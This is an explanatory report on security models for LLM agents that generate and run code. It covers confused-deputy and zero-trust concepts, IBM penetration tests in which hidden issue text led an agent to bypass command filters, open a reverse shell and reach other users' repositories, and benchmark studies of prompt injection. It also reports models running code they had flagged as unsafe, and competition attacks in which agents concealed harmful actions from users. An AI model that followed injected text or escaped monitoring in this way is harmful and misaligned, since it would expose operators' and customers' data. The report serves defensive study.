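# Security models for LLM agents that generate and execute code from external input

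## How cloud systems decide what to trust, and what a code-writing agent changes

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, repeatedly chooses actions, has other software carry them out and reads the results. Many agents can write and run code. A company might use one to fix faults that users report in its software, or to answer billing queries by analysing its sales records. Much of what the agent reads is outside text, meaning anything its operator did not write, such as an issue report, a web page, a file or the output of a tool. The code it writes in response, called generated code, runs without anyone reviewing it first, often on a machine inside the company's cloud network.

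A security model is a set of assumptions about where attacks come from and which components can rely on which others, together with the controls that follow from them. Cloud operators' models were established long before agents, and they usually assume that attacks come from outside the network and that an internal program does only what its developers wrote. An agent that turns outside text into running code undermines both assumptions, because a person with no account or access can influence what a program inside the network does.

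### One request through an ordinary application

Suppose a customer of an online shop asks for a copy of an invoice. The request first reaches the perimeter, the boundary between the shop's network and the outside, where a firewall admits web requests to the shop's public address and drops most other traffic. Behind the firewall, a web server passes the request to the invoice service, a small internal program that handles only invoices. This program runs under a service identity, a cloud account or role that belongs to a program rather than a person, and uses that identity to query the database. The database confirms that the identity has permission to read invoices and returns the record. The audit log records the identity, the record accessed and the time.

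Every step here relies on something that it does not check. The firewall filters traffic by source and destination, so it does not evaluate requests between two internal machines. The database has no direct contact with the customer, and it answers the invoice service's query on the assumption that an entitled customer is behind it. The invoice service is a trusted service in the sense that other systems accept its requests because of where it runs or which identity it holds. An engineer who reads the log assumes that a line with the service's name on it shows the service doing its job.

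All this works fairly well because the invoice service can do very little. Its developers wrote perhaps three database queries, a colleague reviewed them, and, barring bugs, customer input can't add another. The service can therefore do only what was reviewed, and everyone downstream relies on that, mostly without thinking about it.

### Authority that is simply there

The invoice service proves its identity with a credential, a secret such as a key or token. Developers used to write these secrets into programs or copy them onto machines by hand. Cloud providers replaced that practice with the metadata service, an address inside a cloud machine where its programs get temporary credentials. *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities*, a 2019 post by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, explains that the credentials belong to the role the operator has attached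 to the machine and that they change frequently. Microsoft, Google and Oracle offer the same service, according to the SANS Institute, a security training organisation.

Location also protects the metadata service, because only software on the machine can reach its address. AWS warns in its user documentation that potentially any software running there can view the metadata. The 2019 post introduced a second version of the service, aimed partly at a flaw called server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a web application to send a request of the outsider's choosing. The original metadata service would answer the forged request because it comes from the application. Version 2 requires the caller to obtain a session token first, using a type of request that forgeries can rarely imitate. By 2023, AWS had announced that new machine types would support only version 2 unless the customer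 chose otherwise (InfoQ, 2023). The token is a good defence against forged requests, but it does not stop hostile code already running on the machine, because any program there can fetch its own token.

Such credentials are an example of ambient authority, meaning permissions that a program can use merely because they are present in its execution environment (the process, container or virtual machine in which it runs). *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) lists other examples, including keys in environment variables, network routes to internal services, the right to execute commands and write access to shared databases. Nobody grants these permissions for a particular task. They are mostly harmless in the invoice service because the program contains only three queries, so it can do little damage even with a role that could read every table.

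*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes what happens when a program with its own authority takes directions from someone else. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, the compiler kept usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the company gave it permission to write in that directory. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

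The fault is hard to trace to any line of code. Hardy argues that the compiler was correct when its developers wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare added the permission. From then on it held authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given file. In the sense that security engineers took from this paper, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority by someone who lacks that authority.

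Tymshare tried a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder define in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) as unforgeable tickets that prove the presenter's right to the object named on them. Under that scheme, a user gives the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of a name, and a user without a ticket for the billing file cannot make the compiler write to it.

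Saltzer and Schroeder's paper is also the classic source for least privilege, the rule that a program or user should hold only the permissions the job requires. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) lists it among Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles, along with complete mediation, which requires an authorisation check on every access, not only the first. Least privilege would have partly protected Tymshare. If the compiler had been allowed to write only to the statistics file, it could not have destroyed the billing records. But a user could still have directed the debugging output to the statistics file, which Hardy notes also needs protection. Narrower permissions limit the damage a program can do when it is misused, but they don't make it harder to misuse.

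### Zero trust, and the trust it keeps

The weakness of perimeter security has been known for years. *BeyondCorp* (Ward, 2014), an account of how Google redesigned its corporate network, notes that an attacker who gets past the perimeter has relatively easy access to the whole privileged intranet. Google responded by moving its corporate applications onto the internet and no longer requiring a privileged intranet.

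This approach is generally called zero trust, and its standard reference is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), from NIST, the US standards institute. It compares the older design to an airport, where passengers clear one checkpoint and everybody in the boarding area then counts as safe. Zero trust makes this trusted area as small as possible. Designers assume the network is already compromised. They grant access to one resource at a time, for a session, with the least privilege the task needs, and they place the access check close to the resource. A request from an internal machine must meet the same requirements as a request from anywhere else.

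Google then extended the idea from employees to programs, in an architecture named BeyondProd. The description that Google Cloud published (last updated in 2024) follows a single user request through it:

1. A server at the network's edge receives the request and forwards it to the application.
2. The application authenticates the user with a central service and receives a short-lived cryptographic ticket that vouches for that user.
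3. The application calls a storage service and sends the ticket along.
4. The storage service checks that the application's certificate is valid, that the application's identity may call this service and present such tickets, that the ticket itself is valid, and that this particular user may see this particular data. If any check fails, it refuses.

This is a large improvement over the invoice example. The storage service no longer has to assume that the query is on behalf of an entitled customer, because the customer's authority is sent separately from the program's. This also solves a fair part of the confused deputy problem.

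BeyondProd bases its trust in a program on the program's code. A valid certificate implies that the code passed a check at deployment, which confirms, among other things, that a second engineer reviewed the changes and that dedicated machines built the result. The running containers do not change after that, so engineers who want different behaviour rebuild and redeploy. Similar controls are available to ordinary customers. Google Cloud's *Mapping BeyondProd security principles to the blueprint* describes clusters that accept only software images with a valid signature. These controls establish quite rigorously which program is running, but they support conclusions about what it will do only as long as the reviewed code determines its behaviour.

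Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with valid credentials, or a malicious insider, may still access anything the account is permitted to access. Their NIST guidance relies on analyzing access patterns to detect unusual account behavior. In a passage on automated security tools that is still relevant, they also warn that an attacker who can interact with a software agent might trick it into performing a task that the attacker has no privilege to perform.

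### The service becomes an agent

Suppose the shop replaces its invoice service with a billing agent. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), a guide for software engineers, describes how such an agent works. A language model works on one long text document and produces whatever continuation fits best. The document includes the operator's instructions and the user's message. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the software around it runs the tool and adds the result to the document, and the model continues from there.

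A customer writes that the March invoice looks wrong and attaches a spreadsheet. The message and the spreadsheet's contents go into the document. The model writes a script to compare the spreadsheet with the shop's records. A code interpreter, a tool that runs generated code and returns the output to the model, executes the script in an environment that holds the database credentials. The script stops with an error about a missing column. The error message goes into the document, the model writes a corrected script, and the cycle repeats until the model replies to the customer instead of writing more code. Nobody at the shop wrote or read either script before it ran, and the model will write different ones for the next complaint.

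Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a model reads so that it follows them instead of its operator's or user's. Suppose the spreadsheet contains an instruction to add other customers' invoices to the agent's reply. The model receives it as text in the same document as the operator's instructions. The operator can label it as information only, but *Agentic AI and Security* states that no such label is guaranteed to work. Models ignore many injected instructions but follow some.

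Zhang and colleagues trace a long line of software vulnerabilities to computers that keep code and data in the same memory, and compare these with the later injection attacks on websites. Engineers found a clean fix for databases, which lets an application send a query and its values separately so that the database never treats a value as a query. Language models currently have no equivalent separation.

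An agent therefore differs in kind from an ordinary service. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) argue in *When Agents Handle Secrets* that developers fix a microservice's logic when they compile it, whereas an agent's model decides which tools to call based on what it has just read. Authentication does not address this problem, because the spreadsheet came from a genuine customer and the scripts come from the genuine agent. Attestation, a hardware-backed proof of which code a machine is running, does not address it either, because the agent's own code is exactly what the engineers reviewed.

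Under BeyondProd's four checks, the billing agent's certificate is valid and its identity may call the storage service. If the agent must also present the customer's own ticket, the last check still prevents it from obtaining other people's invoices. Many deployments do not require this ticket. Goel describes enterprise agents that run under organisation-wide credentials, so users can obtain material through the agent that they could not open directly. Such an agent has the same problem as Hardy's compiler, but in a worse form, because the compiler took a single file name from its user, while the agent takes whole instructions from anyone whose text it reads.

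Goel models an agent as a tuple *A = (M, T, E, P)*, where *M* is the language model, *T* its tools, *E* the execution environment and *P* the authority available to it. Risk arises when *P* exceeds what the task requires and untrusted input influences how the agent uses that authority through *T*. When the tools include a code interpreter, only the environment limits *T* in practice. Ambient authority therefore matters much more here than in the invoice service, where spare permissions lay idle because no code used them. Generated code can use any permission available to the agent, so the agent's reach, meaning the data and systems that an attacker who steers it can read or change, extends to everything in *P*.

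### An insider that an outsider can steer

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes such agents as controllable insiders, meaning agents with internal access whose actions an outsider can steer through their input. The paper draws on authorised attacks that the team carried out for IBM on two proprietary agent products.

| | Who chooses the actions | How fast | With what authority |
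|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed service | Its developers, before deployment | Machine speed | The service identity, used only as the code allows |
| Hacked service | An attacker, through a flaw in the code | Machine speed | Up to everything the service identity permits |
| Human insider | The employee | Human speed | A personal account |
| Controllable insider | The model, under the influence of whoever wrote its input | Machine speed | Up to everything in the execution environment |

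The billing agent under attack is most like a hacked service. To hack a service, an attacker must find a flaw, and developers can block the attack by fixing it. The billing agent has no equivalent line of code to fix, because its purpose is to read customers' files and act on them. But the attacker has less control over the agent, since exploit code does what its author wrote, while a model may ignore an injected sentence or follow it badly.

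Human insiders have motives, and an employer can interview them, dismiss them or take them to court. An outsider can fool an employee too, but an employee who receives forty strange requests in an hour will probably tell someone. An agent may process all forty, and if the organization runs many copies of it, wording that works on one has a good chance of working on the rest. The agent may also face weaker checks. Rose and colleagues note that software agents sometimes need only a key for administrative tasks where a human user would need multi-factor authentication.

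Running code from external sources is largely a familiar problem. Cloud operators, including hosting companies, have run strangers' code for years, and Google Cloud states that it puts workloads whose source code originates outside Google behind stronger isolation. This precedent suggests treating generated code as a stranger's code, even though one's own agent wrote it. Eykholt and colleagues likewise judge that many weaknesses in agent systems belong to long-familiar classes. But a hosting company can withhold all internal credentials from a stranger's program, while the billing agent needs some access to the invoice database to do its job, and the shop has to decide how much.

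## Two penetration tests in which the agent became an insider

In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM attacked two proprietary agent products and found that both gave generated code far more access than its job needed. Most earlier research had looked at open-source agents. The team, which published its results in May 2026, wanted to know whether proprietary products resist attack better because they go through stricter coding standards and formal review, but these two did not.

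### From a bug report to other people's code

The first product was an assistant for GitHub, a site where software teams keep their code. Each project has a repository for its code and a list of issues, which are bug reports and requests. Almost anyone can write an issue on a public project. When a developer attached a special tag to an issue, the assistant worked on it in two stages.

The localisation stage took the issue's text, all its comments and a copy of the repository. One or more agents looked for the code responsible and described a fix in words, such as adding a check at a given line. A judging component picked one answer, by majority vote or with another model, and the assistant posted it as a comment. If the developers had enabled editing and applied an editing tag, more agents then turned the fix into candidate code changes. A judge model picked one, and the assistant posted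 it as a comment or opened a pull request for a developer to review.

Eykholt and colleagues considered two kinds of attacker. A contributor can read the code and open issues but can't change the code, so this attacker writes an issue and waits for an owner to tag it. An owner has write access to a repository that uses the assistant, and can therefore tag issues and plant hostile files. Owners have little reason to sabotage their own code, but they could have reason to attack the assistant's servers, which also handled other people's code.

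The contributor's job was fairly easy. The assistant compared the error messages in an issue with the code instead of trying to reproduce the bug, and when the two disagreed, it often treated the issue as correct. An attacker could therefore describe a nonexistent error and get the assistant to alter its working copy to match, then propose a fix for it. The assistant also posted detailed comments when an injection failed, and because the assistant was publicly accessible, an attacker could practise on a personal repository until the wording worked.

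An issue could also make the assistant run the attacker's commands. Its terminal tool ran operating-system commands behind filters meant to allow only harmless ones. The testers got past the filters and opened a reverse shell, a connection from the machine to a server they controlled, through which they could send further commands. The code ran in a container, a package of software partly separated from the rest of its machine, but the separation was weak. From inside the container, the testers could reach internal resources, including cloud storage that held copies of the repositories registered with the assistant. An attacker could therefore reach code belonging to others just by writing text on one project.

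The testers had the application's code and a diagram of its infrastructure, which an outsider would lack. They say this only made the work faster. That is convincing for the attack on the repository, which needed only what any user of the assistant can see. An outsider trying to reach the servers would have had to find out by trial and error which commands the filters let through, though the assistant's detailed error comments would have helped.

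The assistant normally ran in internal production clusters, but the testers attacked a copy in an isolated pre-production environment, which is ordinary practice. AWS advises against running real exploits on production agents, because the exploits can trigger tool calls or expose sensitive data, and recommends a test environment that closely replicates production. The study does not specify whose repositories were in the storage the testers reached, so the exposure of real customers' code is inferred from the design.

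### A platform that ran its users' code

The second product let customers of an AI service build chatbots from a library of ready-made tools and publish them at a randomly generated public address. The attacker in this test is a customer with an account. Eykholt and colleagues looked for ways to get from an agent into the underlying platform. They excluded the obvious case of a customer publishing a harmful agent on purpose.

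The agent had two tools that ran Python code, a code interpreter and a tool builder that let customers add their own tools by supplying the code. Neither restricted what the code could do. When the testers prompted the model for code that would open a reverse shell, it identified the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The tool builder had a debugging interface that ran customers' code directly, without the model checking whether it was safe.

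The platform's builders had regarded it as a playground and expected customers to add safeguards before putting an agent into production. But those safeguards protect the customer's agent, not the platform, whose own servers run the code from the first experiment onwards.

Inside the container, the testers found no limits on outbound connections and very little filtering of system calls. They also found root certificates, the addresses of internal services and metadata about internal systems, none of which should have been there. An attacker could use these to move further into the network, although the study does not report that the testers did so. Files also persisted from one container to the next, creating a risk that one user could read files left by another user's session.

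### Consent by tagging

Afterwards, the testers asked the developers which protections they had relied on. The GitHub team said that users who tag an issue are "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent".

GitHub's formatting language allows an issue's source to contain text that does not appear on the page. The owner read the page but the agent received the source, so the owner could approve a harmless-looking issue without seeing everything the agent would get, however carefully they read it. Even if all the text had been visible, the owner would have approved the issue before the model wrote any code, and so could not have agreed to particular commands.

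### Why a list of approved commands failed

The team also relied on an allowlist of commands that the terminal tool would accept. They built it from the commands the agent had used most often in benchmark tests, leaving out dangerous ones such as file deletion. They banned certain options of the approved commands and blocked the operators that redirect output.

Some ordinary utilities for editing text or finding files can start other programs through little-known features. The developers had banned one such feature but missed a close equivalent. Eykholt and colleagues add that any command matching the allowlist skipped the check against the denylist (the list of forbidden commands), so an attacker could append a forbidden command to an approved one.

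Later work suggests that these mistakes stem from the approach itself rather than from a careless team. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) examines 470 security advisories about one popular open-source agent. Seventy-seven concerned the component that decides which commands may run. The paper traces these flaws to a single assumption, that software can work out what a command is by analysing its text.

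Lists of forbidden commands also work poorly. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, collected 1,709 such lists from projects on GitHub. They had a language model propose other ways to do what each list was evidently meant to prevent, then tested the proposals in a sandbox (a restricted environment). Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists failed to block the operation fully. Completing a list would take 217 extra commands on average. The experiment covered only file operations.

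The most direct test of commercial checkers is *ParseGap* (Li, November 2026), which gave each command to a coding agent's unmodified checker and also ran it in a real shell inside an isolated container. A checker failed if it allowed a command whose observed effects broke a read-only policy. All eight products failed on some commands. In one set of 55 cases, the checker interpreted each command the same way as the shell, and the harm came from the options of an approved utility. The strictest checker allowed 9 of these commands and the loosest allowed 47. Mistral Vibe, which has 15 hand-written guards for particular utilities, allowed 20.

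The read-only sandbox in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, prevented lasting changes in all 55 cases when tested alone. But when a command matched an allow rule, Codex CLI also switched the sandbox off, and 39 of the 55 cases then succeeded. Users who added rules for harmless commands unknowingly removed the stronger protection.

Li proposes a stricter gate that translates a command once into an exact plan, checks every argument against permitted forms and then runs the plan without a shell. It admitted none of 4,174 attack cases, and six leading models still completed all 36 standard development tasks under it. Smaller models did less well. Across ten models and a wider set of tasks, completions fell from 93 in 100 to 74. Much better checking is therefore possible, but Li's threat model does not cover reading files outside the project, and the formal guarantees do not extend to programs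 that run the project's own code, such as test runners. An agent that repairs bugs will usually need to run the tests, and anyone who can edit them can then run code, however well the gate analyses commands. The owner in IBM's test could run code in much the same way, through scripts placed in the repository.

### Why the monitoring raised no alarm

The developers' remaining defence was their existing cloud, which had hosted ordinary applications and had logging and monitoring intended to catch anomalous behaviour. They assumed that it would be secure enough for an agent. The monitoring did not flag the attack because, according to Eykholt and colleagues, the activity came from trusted internal services rather than external network addresses.

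They do not name the monitoring products, but the documentation for GuardDuty, AWS's widely used threat detection service, shows how this can happen. According to AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types*, the service's machine-learning model evaluates factors such as which user made a request, from what location, and for which operation. Those factors are sensible for detecting a stolen account, because a thief tends to log in from a new place or call functions that the real user never calls.

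In the GitHub attack, the requests to storage would have carried the assistant's own identity, come from its own machine, and been for repository files, which it handles routinely. None of these factors would have distinguished the attack from the assistant's normal work.

AWS extended the service on the same assumption. GuardDuty originally raised an alert when someone used a machine's credentials from an address outside AWS. Attackers could avoid this by using the credentials from inside another AWS account, so in 2022 AWS added an alert for that. Both alerts depend on the attacker moving the credentials elsewhere. An attacker who steers an agent doesn't need to, because the generated code already runs on the machine the credentials belong to.

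Detectors can also look for departures from a program's normal behaviour, whatever their source. This works well for a fixed service like the shop's invoice program, because any new query would stand out. A coding agent has no such routine, and a legitimate job may take it into directories it has never opened. A detector tuned to its past behaviour will either raise constant alarms or let a great deal through. Cyera, a security company that found four flaws in OpenClaw, made a similar point about an attack that uses the agent's own privileges, telling The Hacker News that "each step looks like normal agent behavior to traditional controls" (*Four OpenClaw Flaws Enable Data Theft, Privilege Escalation, and Persistence*, 2026).

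Cloud monitoring can detect some such attacks, since opening a reverse shell is fairly conspicuous. Google Cloud's *Reverse Shell* describes a detector for this event in containers, and AWS's *GuardDuty Runtime Monitoring finding types* lists alerts based on programs' behavior at the operating-system level. Either might have caught IBM's testers, but the study does not specify whether the developers had enabled anything comparable. An attacker trying to avoid detection could probably have done without the reverse shell, because the terminal tool could already run commands.

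Only the agent's own records would have connected a storage request to the issue that prompted it, but the developers did not always log the agents' reasoning, actions and results. An investigator might have seen that the assistant read some files but been unable to tell why.

This is the study's most important finding and its least detailed. Eykholt and colleagues give it only a few sentences and don't describe the alert rules or say how long the activity lasted. The GitHub test also ran in a pre-production environment, where monitoring can differ from production. The finding is good evidence that monitoring built for ordinary applications can miss a steered agent entirely, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

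### What the attacker controls

In the threat model that follows from the GitHub test, the attacker controls text that the agent will read. This text includes an issue and its comments, plus the repository's files if the attacker is an owner. The attacker may also know the defences well from having practised against them elsewhere.

At the start, the attacker cannot alter the model, the operator's instructions or the agent's program. The attacker also has no internal credentials and no connection to any machine inside the network.

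The defender must still assume that the attacker wrote the generated code. Many injections fail, but nobody can tell in advance which one will work, so the limits on damage have to hold when one does. Chen and Lin likewise treat everything that happens before a command reaches the gate as untrusted, including the model's own decision. Therefore, only components outside the model are left to limit what generated code does.

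Only the first product fully fits the model of the agent as an insider whom outsiders steer through text. On the agent-building platform, the attacker had an account and could supply code directly, without having to persuade a language model. The platform's operator was in effect running a hosting service and had overlooked this. The evidence for such an insider therefore comes from a single product, running open-source language models from 2025.

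Newer models are still vulnerable to this kind of attack. In 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, hid instructions in third-party code that Claude Code and Codex CLI were checking for vulnerabilities, and these made the agents run an attacker's code. The agents used models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

### The same questions put to OpenClaw

In February 2026 Eykholt and colleagues examined the code of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, reasoning that companies often model their own agents on such projects or build directly on them. They reviewed the design but did not attack a running deployment. OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, runs on the user's computer. It takes messages from services such as WhatsApp and Telegram, passes them to a model and runs the tools the model selects.

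OpenClaw had more defences than either commercial product. It had allowlists for people and tools, containers for running tools, and malware scans of add-ons. Its developers had also advertised formal verification (mathematical proof that parts of the system behave as specified), but the repository with that work had disappeared. The rules applied at four levels (global, agent, session and tool), and the precedence between them was complicated. A user could easily write a valid policy that did not do what they intended, and an automated audit would find nothing wrong with it.

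The reviewers' deeper worry was that OpenClaw usually runs with all its user's privileges, and that its main session had no sandbox by default. The agent could therefore change its own settings and code, so an injected instruction could in theory make it switch off its defences. Eykholt and colleagues regard this as inherent in an agent that acts as its user, not a patchable bug. It also weakens the threat model above, because an attacker who cannot modify the agent's program at the start may be able to make the agent rewrite it.

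OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* confirms that, by default, sandboxing is off and commands run on the user's machine without prompts. It describes this as a setup for one trusted operator. OpenClaw's *Security* calls the defaults conservative, with some reason, since most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code and do not process the message. This is a reasonable barrier against strangers who write to the agent, but it does not cover a stranger's web page or file that the trusted operator asks the agent to read.

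In July 2026 the researcher Chinmohan Nayak reported that three flaws in OpenClaw could let a WhatsApp message lead to code running on the host (The Hacker News, *Researcher Details WhatsApp-to-Host Attack Chain Using Three OpenClaw Flaws*, 2026). The maintainers had already patched the flaws and said that the practical impact depended on configuration. Nayak's attack used defects in the code, so it is not quite the scenario that IBM described. Most of OpenClaw's recorded problems are conventional defects like these. Of the 470 advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues studied, more than half concerned the gateway's connections and the messaging channels, and only 11 concerned the text that the model reads.

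### What IBM's team recommends

Eykholt and colleagues group their recommendations under four headings. The right-hand column below shows which part of the GitHub attack each group would have hindered.

| Recommendation | Main measures | Part of the GitHub attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxing | Unprivileged accounts, limits enforced by the operating system, outbound connections only to approved destinations, minimal container images | The reverse shell and the route to internal systems |
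| Fine-grained access control | Permissions that depend on the user, the repository's owner, the data's sensitivity and the current task | Access to other projects' repositories |
| Input and output sanitisation | Detection of hidden instructions, structured checks on tool requests, removal of secrets from replies | The hidden text in the issue |
| Logging and monitoring | Records of the agent's reasoning, actions and results | The missing link between an issue and the commands it caused |

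The study reports no second round of tests with these measures in place, so only argument supports them. Sandboxing and access control are stronger than sanitisation because they limit generated code whether or not anyone recognises an attack. Sanitisation works only if the filter spots the hostile text. An attacker can phrase an instruction in as many ways as a command, so sanitisation has much the same weakness as the command lists.

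Eykholt and colleagues also doubt that ordinary developers will get all this right, and recommend hardened sandboxes that a developer can add with a simple programming call. OpenClaw already has something close to that. Its standard container profile has no network access and a read-only file system, but the user has to turn the profile on.

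## How outside text becomes running code

The attack on IBM's GitHub assistant turned text in an issue into commands that ran on a server. In any agent that runs code, outside text becomes running code in three steps. First, the framework (the software around the model) copies the text into the model's context, the single document that the model works from. The model then writes code based on that document. Finally, the framework passes the code to an interpreter, which runs it.

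In the last step, an ordinary interpreter reliably runs the code. It receives only the code, so it can't treat a line that came from the operator's request differently from one that came from a sentence in a customer's spreadsheet. To stop an attack before anything runs, defenders can filter incoming text, train the model to disregard planted instructions, or scan the generated code. Each of these lowers the share of attacks that succeed, but none guarantees an upper limit on that share.

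### Labels that a model can ignore

The framework first converts the context into tokens, short pieces of text represented as numbers. Special tokens mark where the operator's instructions, the user's message and each tool result begin, and developers train the model to give the operator's instructions and the user's message more weight than tool results. This training changes how likely each output is, but it does not create a separate channel for data like the one databases have. The model still computes each new token from the whole context, including tool results.

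A well-designed framework can stop outsiders from inserting the real marker tokens, but outsiders can still write text that resembles those tokens. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a public competition in which people planted hostile text for agents to read. When they reran some of the successful attacks on 15 models, imitation delimiters and invented user or assistant messages were among the three most effective strategies, each working about 30% of the time.

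Even perfect labels would leave a harder problem, because much of a coding agent's data legitimately consists of instructions. A bug report lists steps to reproduce the fault, and a project's documentation gives the installation command. The agent is supposed to follow some of these instructions, so it has to judge whether the user would want a particular step taken, and an attacker can write a step that looks reasonable. An input filter has to make the same judgement, usually with less information about the task.

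*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) planted instructions in documents that models used to write compliance records, and found that success depended heavily on the kind of instruction. On Claude Sonnet 5, demands to override earlier instructions never worked and attempts to extract data worked 2% of the time. The average success rate across all kinds was 10.7%, so most of the successful attacks were less blatant. GPT-4o, an older model, resisted 70% of the override attempts but followed every instruction to falsify content. Designs that keep outside text away from the model that plans the work avoid part of this problem, but most agents put everything in one context.

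### Attacks on code interpreters

Three studies from 2025 and early 2026 tested what models do when they have an interpreter or a terminal. Nearly all the tested models have since been replaced by newer ones, so the measured rates are out of date. The study designs are still worth understanding, partly because the headline numbers are easy to misread.

*CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, 2026) ran 57,000 tests on two open-source interpreters with six language models. The tests covered 25 risky operations, and each test ran in a container. Scripts then checked whether a file had changed or a process had started, because an agent can refuse in words and still run the code.

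Attacks that the study calls indirect prompt injection succeeded in 71.8% of cases on average, against 59.4% for hostile requests typed by the user. But the first figure combines two tests. Ba and colleagues swapped hostile code into OpenCodeInterpreter's workflow just before execution. The model had no opportunity to refuse, so the 76.5% success rate measures the interpreter's own checks, not prompt injection. In Open Interpreter, they planted hostile text in a tool's output, and the model had to write the hostile code itself. This second version matches an outsider's attack, and it succeeded 65.5% of the time, ranging from 58.3% with GPT-5-mini to 69.6% with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

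Even the 65.5% figure should be interpreted carefully, because many of the operations are ordinary in other circumstances. One example is a request for a script that lists the files in a directory. The agents were fairly good at blocking openly destructive operations but poor at blocking those whose harm depends on context, such as reading a sensitive file.

The study's most useful result for defenders is that, across all attack types, plain-language descriptions of what the code should do succeeded more often than the code itself (62.5% versus 48.4%). OpenCodeInterpreter scans code for forbidden constructs before running it. When users made the hostile request directly, it rejected about 37.5% of the code snippets but only 14.6% of the descriptions. Ba and colleagues suggest that a model tends to copy a snippet it is given, including the forbidden constructs, but writes its own version from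 a description, which may contain none of them.

*Running in CIRCLE?* (Chua, 2025) examines a narrower danger, code that uses up processor time, memory or disk space. Chua sent 1,260 prompts to seven commercial models that ran code in their providers' own interpreters. Refusal rates ranged from 0.5% for GPT-4.1 to 7.1% for o4-mini, and o4-mini completed 70.2% of the tasks. All the prompts came from the user, including the "indirect" ones, which gave an innocent-sounding reason for the request, so the benchmark does not test planted text. Chua also kept the tasks within the limits typical of such interpreters, and it isn't obvious that a model should refuse when a user asks it to create a million small objects.

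CIRCLE is more informative about what happens when the model does not refuse. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused only 4.8% of the prompts, but 65.1% of its runs timed out. Chua attributes the timeouts partly to Google's 30-second limit on running code, which applies regardless of how the model assessed the request.

Of the three studies, *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) came closest to a real compromise. It gave 18 models a terminal and tried to make each one install malware. A direct request worked on 17 models. Instructions in white text on a white background worked on 15, when the agent retrieved the document containing them while answering an innocent question. All 18 models ran the command when a second agent passed it on.

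These figures count vulnerable models. The study tested each model on six prompts, up to three times each, and classified it as vulnerable if a single attempt succeeded. A model that failed in 10% of runs would have about an 85% chance of being classified as vulnerable over 18 independent runs. The study therefore shows that almost every model could fail, but gives little evidence of how often.

The two-agent result is the most troubling of the three. One agent read the poisoned document and sent the other a request to run a command, with no sign that the request came from an outsider. Three models that had resisted the hidden text ran the same command in this arrangement. Labeling outside text is of little use if the label is lost when an agent rephrases the text.

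### Scanning the code before it runs

Scanning generated code is attractive because, if a filter removes the dangerous code, it doesn't matter how the attacker persuaded the model to write it. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes how the company's red team, staff who attack its own systems, tested this idea on an internal analytics tool. The tool used PandasAI, an open-source library that turns questions about data into Python code and runs it.

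A question passed through several stages. One prompt checked that the topic was acceptable, another step identified what data and what kind of chart the user wanted, and the model then wrote the code. The library tried to remove dangerous operations from the code before running it. The red team got past every stage. The library's filter allowed certain trusted packages, but hostile code could use them to reach functions in other packages they had imported.

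An outside researcher publicly reported a problem in April 2023. NVIDIA reported more in June 2024, and the maintainers released a fix the next month. On 20 November they confirmed that the fix stopped the original demonstration, but five days later NVIDIA sent them a new one that bypassed it. The maintainers have since added an extension that runs the code in a container and a check in which a language model reviews the code, though NVIDIA thinks attackers can bypass that check too. NVIDIA concludes that sanitisation is "defense-in-depth, not a primary control".

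One published demonstration replaces the language model with a stub that always returns hostile code. This is a good way to test a scanner because the model's refusals can't hide the scanner's faults. The demonstration is also relevant to planted text, even though NVIDIA's attackers typed their own questions, because the scanner receives only the code, regardless of who prompted it.

Better engineering would have closed these particular holes, but computer scientists have known since the 1950s that no program can determine what every other program will do when it runs. A scanner can get around this by rejecting everything it can't verify, as Li's strict command gate does, but it will then also reject some legitimate work. The harm also often depends on facts outside the code. When the shop's billing agent queries the database for a particular invoice, the same query is correct if the customer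 owns that invoice and a data breach if someone else does.

### What attackers achieve against newer models

Dziemian and colleagues analysed a competition organised by Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI and several AI developers. Across 41 scenarios, 464 people made 271,588 attack attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scenarios with coding agents had the lowest average success rate, 2.51%. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no hint of it in its final reply to the user.

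The participants could read the whole conversation before planting their text and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability within a single turn. That seems right given what the attackers knew, but the rates also include every failed attempt made while developing a working attack. Finished attacks succeeded far more often. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Opus 4.5 itself was beaten at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios used for scoring.

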